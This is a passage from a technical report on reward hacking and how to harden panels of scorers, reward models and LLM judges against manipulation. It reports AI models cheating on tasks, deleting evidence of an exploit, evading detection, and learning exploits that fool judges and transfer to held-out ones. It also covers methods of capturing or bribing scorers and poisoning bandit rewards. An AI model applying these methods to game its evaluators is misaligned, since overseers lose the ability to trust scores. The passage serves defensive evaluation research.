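A language model can review far more transcripts than people can, but the operator has to measure how much it misses. AISI tested its reviewing model on cases of cheating that people had already identified. If a reviewer catches 80% of cases and raises no false alarms, a reported cheating rate of 12.6% implies a true rate of about 16%. The operator should also store transcripts where the agent can't change them, because Anthropic has documented a model that deleted its exploit after using it. Clean transcripts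 are weaker evidence of honest behavior when the model is more capable. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misconduct, they may have learned to evade detection.

Finally, the operator should score the results twice, counting cheating as failure and then as success. If a model leads by 5 points and rescoring removes at most 2, the cheating that the operator found does not change its rank. If the two scores support different conclusions, the operator should fix the flaw that allowed the cheating, rerun the affected tasks, and read the new transcripts to check whether the model has found another way to cheat.

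## Calculating what additional scorers add to the cost

When an operator combines the results of several scorers, the difficulty of manipulating them depends on the attack and doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to their number. An attacker can capture scorers, for instance by paying labellers or corrupting the data behind a reward model, and then control the scores they give. Protection against this depends mainly on the aggregation rule. An attacker can also look for an output that misleads all the scorers at once, without capturing any of them, which is easier when the scorers often make the same mistakes.

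### Capturing some of the scorers

Suppose nine scorers rate a response from 0 to 1 and the operator takes the mean. Each scorer the attacker controls can raise the mean by at most a ninth, or 0.11, so raising it by 0.3 requires at least three. Three are enough only if their honest scores would have averaged 0.1 or less. If all nine would have given 0.5, each controlled scorer can add only 0.056, and the attacker needs six.

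The median of nine scores is the fifth when they are sorted. An attacker who captures five scorers can set it anywhere on the scale, but one who captures four can't raise it above the highest remaining honest score. This limit is tighter the more closely the honest scorers agree. If the nine honest scores would be 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, an attacker who captures the four lowest scorers and has them report 1 raises the median from 0.5 to 0.9. That is a rise of 0.4, while the mean rises by only 0.27, so the median isn't always harder to move than the mean on a bounded scale.

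Using the minimum of the scores protects against inflation. To raise the minimum to a target, an attacker must control every scorer whose honest score is below that target, which means all nine if their honest scores are the same. But an attacker who controls just one scorer can lower the minimum to 0.

| Manipulation, if honest scorers agree | Captures needed, mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
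| Raise a score from 0 to 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Raise a score from 0.5 to 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Lower a score from 0.5 to 0.2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

An attacker can also promote a response by lowering its competitor's score. Suppose honest scorers rate response A at 0.9 and response B at 0.2, and one hostile scorer gives A a 0 and B a 1. The minimum is now 0 for A and still 0.2 for B, so B wins even though its combined score has not risen.

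Many reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so a single captured scorer can move the mean of nine scores by any amount. The median stays within the range of the honest scores even if four of the nine scorers are captured. When nobody is attacking, though, the median is less precise than the mean because it ignores much of the information in the scores. If honest errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the median of nine scores is only about as precise as the mean of six.

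These counts hold only if the attacker has to capture scorers one at a time. Nine reward models trained on one preference dataset may all learn from the same corrupted labels, and one change to a company's model affects every judge that runs on it. An operator should therefore count the separate sources an attacker would have to corrupt.

### Scorers with interests of their own

Labellers with a stake in the result may misreport without anyone having to capture them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labellers who each want the trained model to suit their own preferences. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

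One of the paper's examples has two labellers and two responses. Response A scores 0.5 on each of two features, while response B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. The first labeller values only the first feature, and the second labeller values only the second. If both report honestly, A has an average value of 0.5 and B has 0.375, so a method that maximises the average chooses A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature, A's apparent average falls to 0.25 and the method chooses B. The lie raises that labeller's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the true average from 0.5 to 0.375. In the worst case, one strategic labeller can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

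Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a strategyproof method, one that removes every incentive to lie, cannot guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average value, where $k$ is the number of labellers. With five labellers, the limit is a fifth. The proof relies on a 1970s voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. A rule that follows one of five labellers can give the other four no value.

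Their median-based algorithm avoids this result by adding the assumption that training can adjust each feature independently. The example violates this assumption, since the only way to get more of the first feature is to give up the second. The algorithm estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature separately. A labeller whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating, and understating can only lower it, which the labeller doesn't want. Since the estimates are uncertain, the algorithm chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights that fit the data.

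A labeller can still gain a little from estimation error, but the gain shrinks as each labeller compares more responses, provided that the comparisons cover the range of models that training could produce. The price in accuracy is a shortfall in average value of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{k}} + k\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}},$$

where $f$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller and $c$ is larger when the comparisons cover the best model poorly. The first term arises because the median preference differs from the average one. The second is estimation error, which the median rule multiplies by $k$. Four times as many labellers would halve the first term, but to stop the second from growing, each labeller would have to make 16 times as many comparisons, or 64 times as many in total. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the real price may be lower. It also covers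 only preferences that are weighted sums of known features.

The median can fail if labellers want influence for its own sake. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models labellers who report probabilities over many rounds and want as much weight as possible in the combined result. Under a median rule, each wants the system to use their report, so the reports converge on a common value that may match nobody's opinion. Equal averaging also fails, because inaccurate labellers keep as much weight as accurate ones.

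Hao and Duan's remedy multiplies each labeller's weight after every round by $1 - \alpha e$, where $e$ is the average squared difference between the labeller's reported probabilities and what users later preferred. Labellers minimise the expected value of $e$ by reporting their honest beliefs. With five labellers and 100 rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ is 0.12. A labeller with an error of 0.05 then ends up with 11 times the weight of one who always answers 50%, whose error is 0.25. The method depends on observing users' real preferences afterwards, and Hao and Duan tested it only with synthetic labellers.

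Operators can also pay scorers for accuracy. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, analyse recommenders who estimate a probability and have a stake in the decision based on it. Let the decision be $\ell$ times the average estimate of $n$ recommenders. The operator has a total budget $\beta$ for accuracy payments, and the recommenders' outside stakes add up to $\gamma$ per unit of the decision. Ignoring constants and logarithms, even the best payment scheme can't guarantee less manipulation than

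$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n}.$$

Under a simple payment rule, each recommender can earn up to $\beta/n$, and exaggerating by $x$ lowers expected pay by $(\beta/n)x^2$. That exaggeration is worth $c\ell x/n$ to a recommender with a stake of $c$, so the most profitable $x$ is $c\ell/2\beta$. If every recommender exaggerates by their most profitable amount, the decision moves by $\gamma\ell^2/(2\beta n)$. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so very small exaggerations barely lower expected pay, and no finite budget removes them all.

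For example, ten graders might share up to $1,000 for estimating whether careful judges would accept an answer. The answer's score is their average estimate. If moving the score from 0 to 1 would be worth a total of $1,000 to the graders, the score ends up 0.05 too high. Doubling the payments halves this error. Doubling the number of graders also halves it, but only if the new graders have no stake in the score.

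A large enough accuracy budget can, however, prevent bribery entirely. In the paper's model, the briber promises graders a share of the final decision. The briber therefore pays for the whole decision, including the part that honest estimates would have produced anyway, but gains only from the increase. Under the simple payment rule, with ten graders and an honest score of 0.5, this kind of bribe becomes unprofitable once the accuracy budget reaches a tenth of what the briber would gain from moving the score from 0 to 1. If that gain is $100,000, the budget must be at least $10,000.

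A briber who can see the individual estimates could pay for each exaggeration directly, which the model doesn't allow. Raising all ten estimates by 0.05 would cost the graders $25 in expected pay and gain the briber $5,000. An operator who relies on accuracy payments should therefore hide individual estimates from outsiders.

### When cross-checks recover the true reward

Captured scorers do no harm if enough honest ones can contradict them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when this is possible for a learner that moves between states and observes a reward in each. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

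Without some limit on corruption, the learner can't work out the true reward. Any set of observations fits two opposite accounts of which states are good and bad, each assuming different corruption, and a learner that does well under one account does badly under the other. Limiting the number of corrupt states may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with at most two corrupt states in which a learner that tries to maximise the true reward still does almost as badly as possible. With ten states that could be corrupt, it can lose 90% of the reward it could have had.

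The learner observes each state's reward only from inside that state, so no other observation can contradict the reading in the shower. Suppose it could sometimes learn one state's reward while in another, for example from a person's careful evaluation. Take two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and assume that at most one state corrupts the learner's observations. If the learner observes in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, those values must be right, because if either were wrong, both states would have corrupted its observations. If it had observed the same values but each only from inside its own state, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

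The learner can recover every state's true reward if it can observe each state either from one that is certain to be uncorrupted or from more than $2q$ states, of which at most $q$ are corrupt. In the second case, at most $q$ observations are wrong, so the correct ones, which all agree, form a majority. With nine observers, the learner can tolerate four corrupt ones, the same number as the median. The proof guarantees that the learner finishes in finite time, but its bound is 49 million steps even with ten states, four actions and an average of at most three steps to reach any state from any other.

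The theorem assumes that correct observations agree exactly, and that corruption depends on where the learner is, not on what it is evaluating. The second assumption holds for a broken sensor but fails when a response misleads everyone who reads it. A majority of honest scorers can then be wrong at the same time.

### Finding an output that misleads the scorers together

The earlier bound for a single scorer with light-tailed errors, $d^2/2s^2$ nats for an average error of $d$, extends to the mean of $J$ scorers once we know the scale of its error. If every scorer's error has variance $s^2$ and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is $r$, the error of the mean has variance

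$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{J}\right),$$

a standard formula that Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use for groups of judges. Averaging makes each scorer's separate errors partly cancel, but leaves the shared part unchanged. Substituting this variance for $s^2$ gives

$$K \ge \frac{d^2}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{r + (1-r)/J} \text{ nats.}$$

The second factor is how much the extra scorers add to the least possible cost.

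| Scorers | Cost multiplier, $r = 0$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 |
| Upper limit | None | 5 | 2 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that all scorers have errors of the same size, that the error of the mean has a tail no heavier than that of a normal distribution with the variance above, and that the scorers stay fixed while the model changes.

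The difference is larger in samples than in nats. With one scorer, an average error of $2s$ requires at least 2 nats, which is the divergence of best-of-20 sampling. Five independent scorers raise the minimum to 10 nats, or best-of-60,000. At a correlation of 0.5, five scorers raise it only to 3.3 nats, or about best-of-75, and adding more can never raise it above 4 nats, or about best-of-150. Real correlations are well above zero. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.21 among ten judge models, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 among nine.

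The assumption about tails is the weakest, because two groups of scorers can have the same correlation but very different rare errors. For example, five scorers might have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, except that one response in a million contains a flaw that adds 20 points to all five scores. The flaw raises the correlation only to 0.0004. A model that gives a flawed response half the time has an average error of 10, which takes only 6.2 nats, compared with the roughly 250 given by the formula.

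An attacker may not have to mislead every scorer. One reward model scored the optimised gibberish described earlier about 47 points too high. If four others on the same scale scored it correctly, the mean of the five would still be about 9 points too high. To cause a large error in the median, the text would have to mislead at least three of the five, and to cause one in the minimum, it would have to mislead all five. The minimum is never above the mean, so the lower bound on cost also applies to the minimum.

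By the same reasoning, the average inflation under best-of-$n$ selection is at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, where $v$ is the variance above, ignoring errors shared by every candidate. Afrin and Shihab show that the selected response's true value falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this limit on average. In their simulations with bell-curve errors, the average inflation never exceeded 56% of its limit and the average shortfall never exceeded 12%, so the limits can greatly overstate the typical harm.

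They then compared aggregation rules on 120 school arithmetic problems, using five scorers to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. Picking the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and using the minimum score gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. Perfect choices would have reached 37%. The answers were ordinary samples from the model, so this comparison doesn't show how the rules would perform against text designed to exploit them.

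Disagreement between scorers can reveal some errors, but not the ones they share. If all five overrate a response by 1 point, their scores are exactly what they would be if the response were 1 point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so an operator needs some outside evidence of the true value.

### Adding checks for false claims

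Some scorers only accept or reject a claim, such as an agent's report that it has finished a task. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives a bound for a group of such checks. If each of $J$ checks catches a false claim with probability $p$, independently of the others, the claim gets past all of them with probability

$$(1-p)^J.$$

Five independent checks that each catch half of false claims let 3.1% through. Su treats this as a limit on gaming, assuming that an agent loses at least as much when caught as it would have gained from the false claim.

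The limit applies to false claims that pass as a share of all claims, and their share of accepted claims can be higher. If 70% of an agent's claims are false, the false claims that pass make up 2.2% of all its claims but 6.8% of those the operator accepts. Extra checks also reject more honest work, because one objection is enough to reject a claim. If each check wrongly objects to 2% of true claims, five independent checks reject 9.6% of them. A single hostile check could reject every true claim, as with the minimum.

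Su's experiments provide little evidence for the bound. In a simulated workload, basing the review on one measure instead of several raised the share of false claims only from 11.5% to 11.7%. In 240 runs with real language models, false claims were too rare to test the bound, occurring in no more than 1.7% of runs under any condition.

Su acknowledges that the bound fails if the checks aren't independent. Suppose all five checks miss the same 20% of false claims, and each catches half of the rest independently. The share that gets through is then

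$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^5 = 0.225,$$

or 22.5%. An operator who tested each check separately would find that it catches 40% of false claims, and would wrongly predict that five together let only 7.8% through. Adding five more checks with the same blind spot would lower the true figure only to 20.1%. Even that assumes the agent doesn't know where the blind spot is. An agent that does can restrict its false claims to the ones that every check misses, and all of them will get through.

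## Testing whether scorers make the same mistakes

An operator who adds scorers to a panel needs to know how many mistakes they share. Scorers that learned from the same data tend to share its biases, such as a preference for long answers. Reward models built from the same base model start with the same internal representation of text, so they tend to misjudge unfamiliar text in the same way. Judge models with the same instructions, such as to check whether a solution is correct, may all accept a convincing wrong solution, even if different companies developed them.

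The easiest way to measure how much scorers' mistakes overlap is to count how often two scorers agree when both are wrong in existing test results. But ordinary answers may not contain the flaws that would emerge during training. A more informative test is to optimise a model against one scorer, then check how far the others disagree about its outputs and whether the same exploit works on them.

### Ensembles of reward models

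Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported large benefits from combining reward models. They used the gold-and-proxy design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplying the labels. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data and differing only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

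With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy. The gain reached about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. No overoptimisation occurred when the ensemble used its minimum score or penalised disagreement, but using the mean score led to overoptimisation with the noisy labels. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its final gold score.

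Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task as a reward model. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose members came from different ones.

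The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they differed much more on selected outputs. When a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21 points. Scores from reward models built on the same pretrained model rose by 89% as much, and scores from those built on different pretrained models rose by 76% as much. Held-out reward models that shared the pretraining therefore detected less than half as much inflation as those pretrained separately.

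Ensembles of reward models also worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When a larger reward model scored the summaries, those chosen by a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time. Using an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and using one whose members differed in pretraining raised it to 90.0%.

Reward models shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed many of the numbers. Every model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so the combined score was higher too.

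The labels explain part of the difference between the two studies. In the synthetic design, a bias in the gold model can't count as an error. Coste and colleagues added random noise, which gave the proxies no common bias to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, checked the outputs for strange habits, and used a second evaluator that was not trained on the preference data. They measured more reward hacking with that evaluator than with the larger reward model. They also trained each model roughly to convergence, which gave it more opportunity to find errors that all the scorers shared.

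The results are compatible if ensembles remove errors that depend on the seed and leave the errors that the models share. But a developer can't find all the shared errors by inspecting the labels. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the reward models probably came to score lists higher by extrapolating in the same direction.

Using unrelated models as scorers doesn't necessarily prevent them from making the same mistakes. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would call the answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising.

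They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Under the averaging rule, one low estimate could lower the reward sharply. If three evaluators give an answer a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The model still learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly. Showing the evaluator the known answer for just 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse.

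### Wrong answers that models have in common

Large comparisons of language models suggest that using models from different developers provides only limited diversity in their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

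On HELM, pairs from the same company agreed only 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 13 points more agreement. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones overlap. (Some of those may be questions with a wrong stored answer, which would make accurate models look wrong together.)

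This overlap directly affects grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underestimated the accuracy of models that were more accurate than itself.

Taking a vote among models may not help if they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

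Agreement on wrong answers doesn't show how often two models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore counts identical wrong answers as a share of all cases in which at least one model is wrong. If the two models have error rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, and err independently, the expected share is

$$\frac{p_i p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i p_j}\,h,$$

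where $h$ is how often other models choose the same answer when both are wrong. With error rates of 30% and $h = 0.6$, the expected share is 11%. A much higher figure would mean that this pair has more in common than its error rates and the usual tempting answers explain.

If judges can only accept or reject, two that are wrong about the same answer must have given the same verdict, so measuring how often they agree when both are wrong can't show whether they tend to make the same mistakes. A better test is to compare how often both accept a wrong answer with the product of their individual rates of accepting wrong answers.

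The usual measure for numerical scores is the correlation between errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how similarly the models reason. An event either happens or it doesn't, so two forecasters who both sensibly give it a 60% chance will have identical errors. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions.

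### Whether an exploit of one judge works on others

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K problems. The share of its answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then showed the model's wrong answers to judges that were not used in the training. The last column gives the rise in false acceptances as a share of the largest possible rise.

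| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 17% |

The exploit transferred to every judge, though much less to Llama than to Gemma. The model's accuracy was low because Zhou made it answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When it could reason, about 80% of its answers were right, which left far fewer wrong answers to exploit.

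*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found weaker transfer. Wang trained two small Qwen models against separate Qwen judges, then had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rescore wrong answers that had fooled those judges. For answers that had fooled the weakest judge, the rise in Llama's acceptance rate over its rate for ordinary wrong answers was 5% of the possible rise in one case and −18% in the other, meaning Llama accepted fewer of them than of ordinary wrong answers. The figures for the two stronger judges ranged from 7% to 36%, though some may be too high because the grading program had misread correct answers as wrong.

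The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhou's 17% for Llama falls within Wang's range for the stronger judges, and Wang didn't test Gemma. The comparison is rough because Wang rescored only answers that had already fooled a judge. Both results suggest that an operator should test particular pairs of judges and not assume that judges from different developers make different mistakes.

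Training against several judges at once can produce more general exploits. Zhou combined Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges and required all three to accept an answer. Training against this panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

In these experiments, the instructions the judges shared mattered more than who had developed each judge. When Zhou told the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, the rate fell to 1.2%. This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming tasks, the same instruction made a smaller judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

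An exploit learned against one judge can also work on a much stronger one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring. The model learned to decline requests and persuade the judge that declining was right. These replies also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, which had supplied the judge's training labels. On a creative writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, they beat the reference model's answers about 90% of the time. These results show that a high score from a stronger held-out model can come from the same exploit, but they aren't evidence of transfer between unrelated developers, because both stronger judges come from OpenAI.

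### A test for a proposed panel

The test therefore needs people as well as held-out scorers.

1. Collect trusted human scores for a few hundred of the starting model's outputs. Adjust each numerical scorer so that its average error on them is zero. Reward models also need a common reference response for each prompt.
2. Optimise the model against part of the panel, at least as hard as the planned training run will.
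3. Have the whole panel score the new outputs, and have people score them without seeing the panel's scores.
4. Repeat the test with different scorers held out. Finally, optimise against the whole panel and compare it with the human scores.

If the held-out scores rise and the human scores don't, the exploit has transferred.

The operator can then calculate the effective number of scorers, which is how many scorers with independent errors would be as useful as the panel. With $J$ scorers, let $e_j$ be the error of scorer $j$ on an output and $\bar e$ the average of the $J$ errors. Then

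$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}[e_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\bar e^{\,2}]}.$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is $J$ if the errors are independent and average zero, and 1 if they are identical. When the errors are equally large and average zero, it matches the cost multiplier for correlated scorers. But correlation is unaffected by a shift that raises every score by the same amount, and optimisation often causes such a shift. If five scorers all overrate the optimised outputs by 2 points and otherwise have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between their errors is zero but $N_{\text{eff}}$ is only 1.2.

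In Zhou's three-company panel, for example, the model trained against the Qwen judge, and the Llama and Gemma judges were held out. The stored answers take the place of human scores. An acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, so accepting a wrong answer is an error of 1.

After training, the model gave about 1,053 wrong answers. If the three judges erred independently, they would all have accepted 47% of these, the product of their individual acceptance rates (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). They actually all accepted 581, or 55%. Before training, the expected rate was 24% and the actual rate was 44%. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8 only because each judge had become so easy to fool that unanimous mistakes would have been common even if their errors were independent.

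The correlations between pairs of judges after training ranged from 0.29 to 0.38. At the midpoint of 0.335, a calculation from correlation alone gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.335), or 1.8 effective judges. The formula above divides the average acceptance rate, 0.797, by the mean square of the judges' average error, which the same correlations imply is about 0.708. The result is 1.1 effective judges out of three.

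An operator with these results should replace Gemma first, because its false acceptances rose almost as much as those of the judge under attack. Llama was less affected by the exploit, but it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The panel needs a scorer that doesn't rely on whether a solution looks right.

### What diversity costs

People and programs are the obvious candidates for scorers that make different mistakes from judge models. In principle, adding one equally accurate scorer with independent errors to a single judge model doubles the minimum optimisation cost. Adding more judge models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 could at most double it, however many were added.

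Some of the best evidence that scorers make the same mistakes comes from programming problems. Zhou found that judges from the Qwen and Gemma families unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Those programs failed unit tests, which checked what the code did instead of how it looked. But many tasks have no such test, and where one exists, a model may be able to tamper with it.

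Human errors aren't fully independent of the models' errors either, because reward models learn from human preferences, including the preference for confident writing. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback became better at misleading human evaluators.

A scorer's accuracy matters as well as its independence. If an independent scorer's errors have twice the standard deviation of the existing judge's, averaging the two equally makes the minimum cost of manipulation 20% lower than with the judge alone. Weighting each by its accuracy would make it 25% higher than with the judge alone, but the operator needs trusted scores to work out the weights.

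The largest obstacle is cost. Liu and colleagues ran their reasoning judge for about 120 hours on 32 A100 GPUs, the same number they used to train the model. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the judge cost about $7,700, and a panel of five similar judges would cost about $38,000. The run scored at least 1.2 million responses. Paying people an assumed $5 to judge each one carefully would have cost at least $6 million.

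Separate pretraining also takes a lot of compute, and ensembles that differ only in their seeds may not be worth even the smaller amount they need. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with several internal expert networks and merged them into a network of ordinary size. In tests with one small base model, reinforcement learning against the merged version generally reached higher gold scores than reinforcement learning against ensembles of four reward models. But the gold model had learned from the same preference data, so it may have missed errors that all these models shared.

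Using people only in the held-out test is much cheaper. Four rounds with 200 human judgements each would cost $4,000. The optimisation runs would cost more, about $15,000 each if they resembled the run by Liu and colleagues. Best-of-n sampling is a cheaper substitute for these runs. Coste and colleagues generated and scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts in about 700 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,400 at the same price. However, sampling at that scale reaches a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats, so a panel that passes could still fail later in a long training run.

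## Choosing how to verify and correct scores

Trusted human scores cost too much to collect for every output, so an operator has to choose which scores to verify and how to correct the wrong ones. The theory is most complete for the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees a noisy reward after each choice. For example, a news site faces this problem when it chooses which article to show each visitor and counts a click as a reward.

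### Attack and verification in a bandit problem

Suppose there are $K$ options and $T$ rounds, and each option has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1 that the learner doesn't know. Regret is the total true reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best option. Good algorithms keep it to the order of $\log T$, because they try inferior options less and less often. One of them, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), chooses the option with the highest value of

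$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{8\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward the learner has seen from option $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times it has chosen that option, and $t$ is the current round. The square root is a bonus for options that the learner has rarely tried.

An attacker who can change rewards before the learner sees them picks an inferior option as the target and sets the reward to 0 whenever the learner chooses anything else. The target soon looks best, so the learner chooses it almost every time, and the attacker can leave those rewards unchanged. The learner chooses another option only when that option's exploration bonus exceeds the target's average reward $\mu_A$, which happens about $8\log T/\mu_A^2$ times per option over $T$ rounds. With ten options and a target whose average is 0.5, the attacker has to corrupt about 4,000 rewards over a million rounds and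 about 6,000 over a billion.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) showed that an attacker can take over any bandit algorithm, even without knowing which one it is, with total corruption of the rewards of order $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proved that no attacker can take over UCB with a smaller order of corruption. Whatever rewards it receives, UCB eventually tries every option at least $\log(t/2)$ times by round $t$, and a smaller amount of corruption can't outweigh the uncorrupted rewards from those trials. This is a lower bound on the corruption needed for manipulation, which is rarely available for neural networks.

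The learner can defend itself with verified rewards, which the attacker can't change. It verifies every reward during an initial trial period, continues until the chance of having picked the wrong option is at most $1/T$, and then sticks with the winner and ignores all later rewards. The attacker can corrupt every unverified reward without affecting the result. The number of verified rewards is of order

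$$\sum_i \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap in average reward between the best option and option $i$. Rangi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can restore regret of order $\log T$ with fewer than order $\log T$ verified rewards.

The number of verified rewards needed depends far more on the gap $\Delta$ between the options' average rewards than on the number of rounds $T$. With two options and a known gap, a standard bound shows that $\log T/\Delta^2$ verified rewards for each option are enough. Over a million rounds, a gap of 0.1 takes about 2,800 verified rewards in total, or $14,000 at an assumed $5 each. A gap of 0.01 takes about 276,000, or $1.4 million. If the operator can afford only $B$ verified rewards and the attacker has no limit, some problems will always have gaps too small for $B$ rewards to resolve. With $K$ options, the regret on those problems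 is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$, so halving this minimum takes four times as many verified rewards.

An operator can also make attacks harder by hiding each of the learner's choices until the attacker has committed to a change. Rangi and colleagues cite an algorithm called BARBAR, against which such an attacker needs an amount of corruption proportional to $T$ instead of $\log T$.

Several of these assumptions do not hold for language models. A bandit learner can verify each of its few options many times, but a language model can write so many different responses that it may never repeat one. An attacker may need even less corruption when scores have no upper limit, as with many reward models. The theorems also assume that verified rewards are correct, but a persuasive answer can mislead careful judges. Finally, a bandit learner can stop learning once it has found the best option, while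 a language model in training keeps changing in response to unverified scores.

Choosing between two finished models is much closer to a bandit problem. If judges would accept one model's answers 10 percentage points more often, verifying about 300 answers from each is enough to pick the better model with 95% confidence, and it costs $3,000.

### Retraining a reward model on fresh labels

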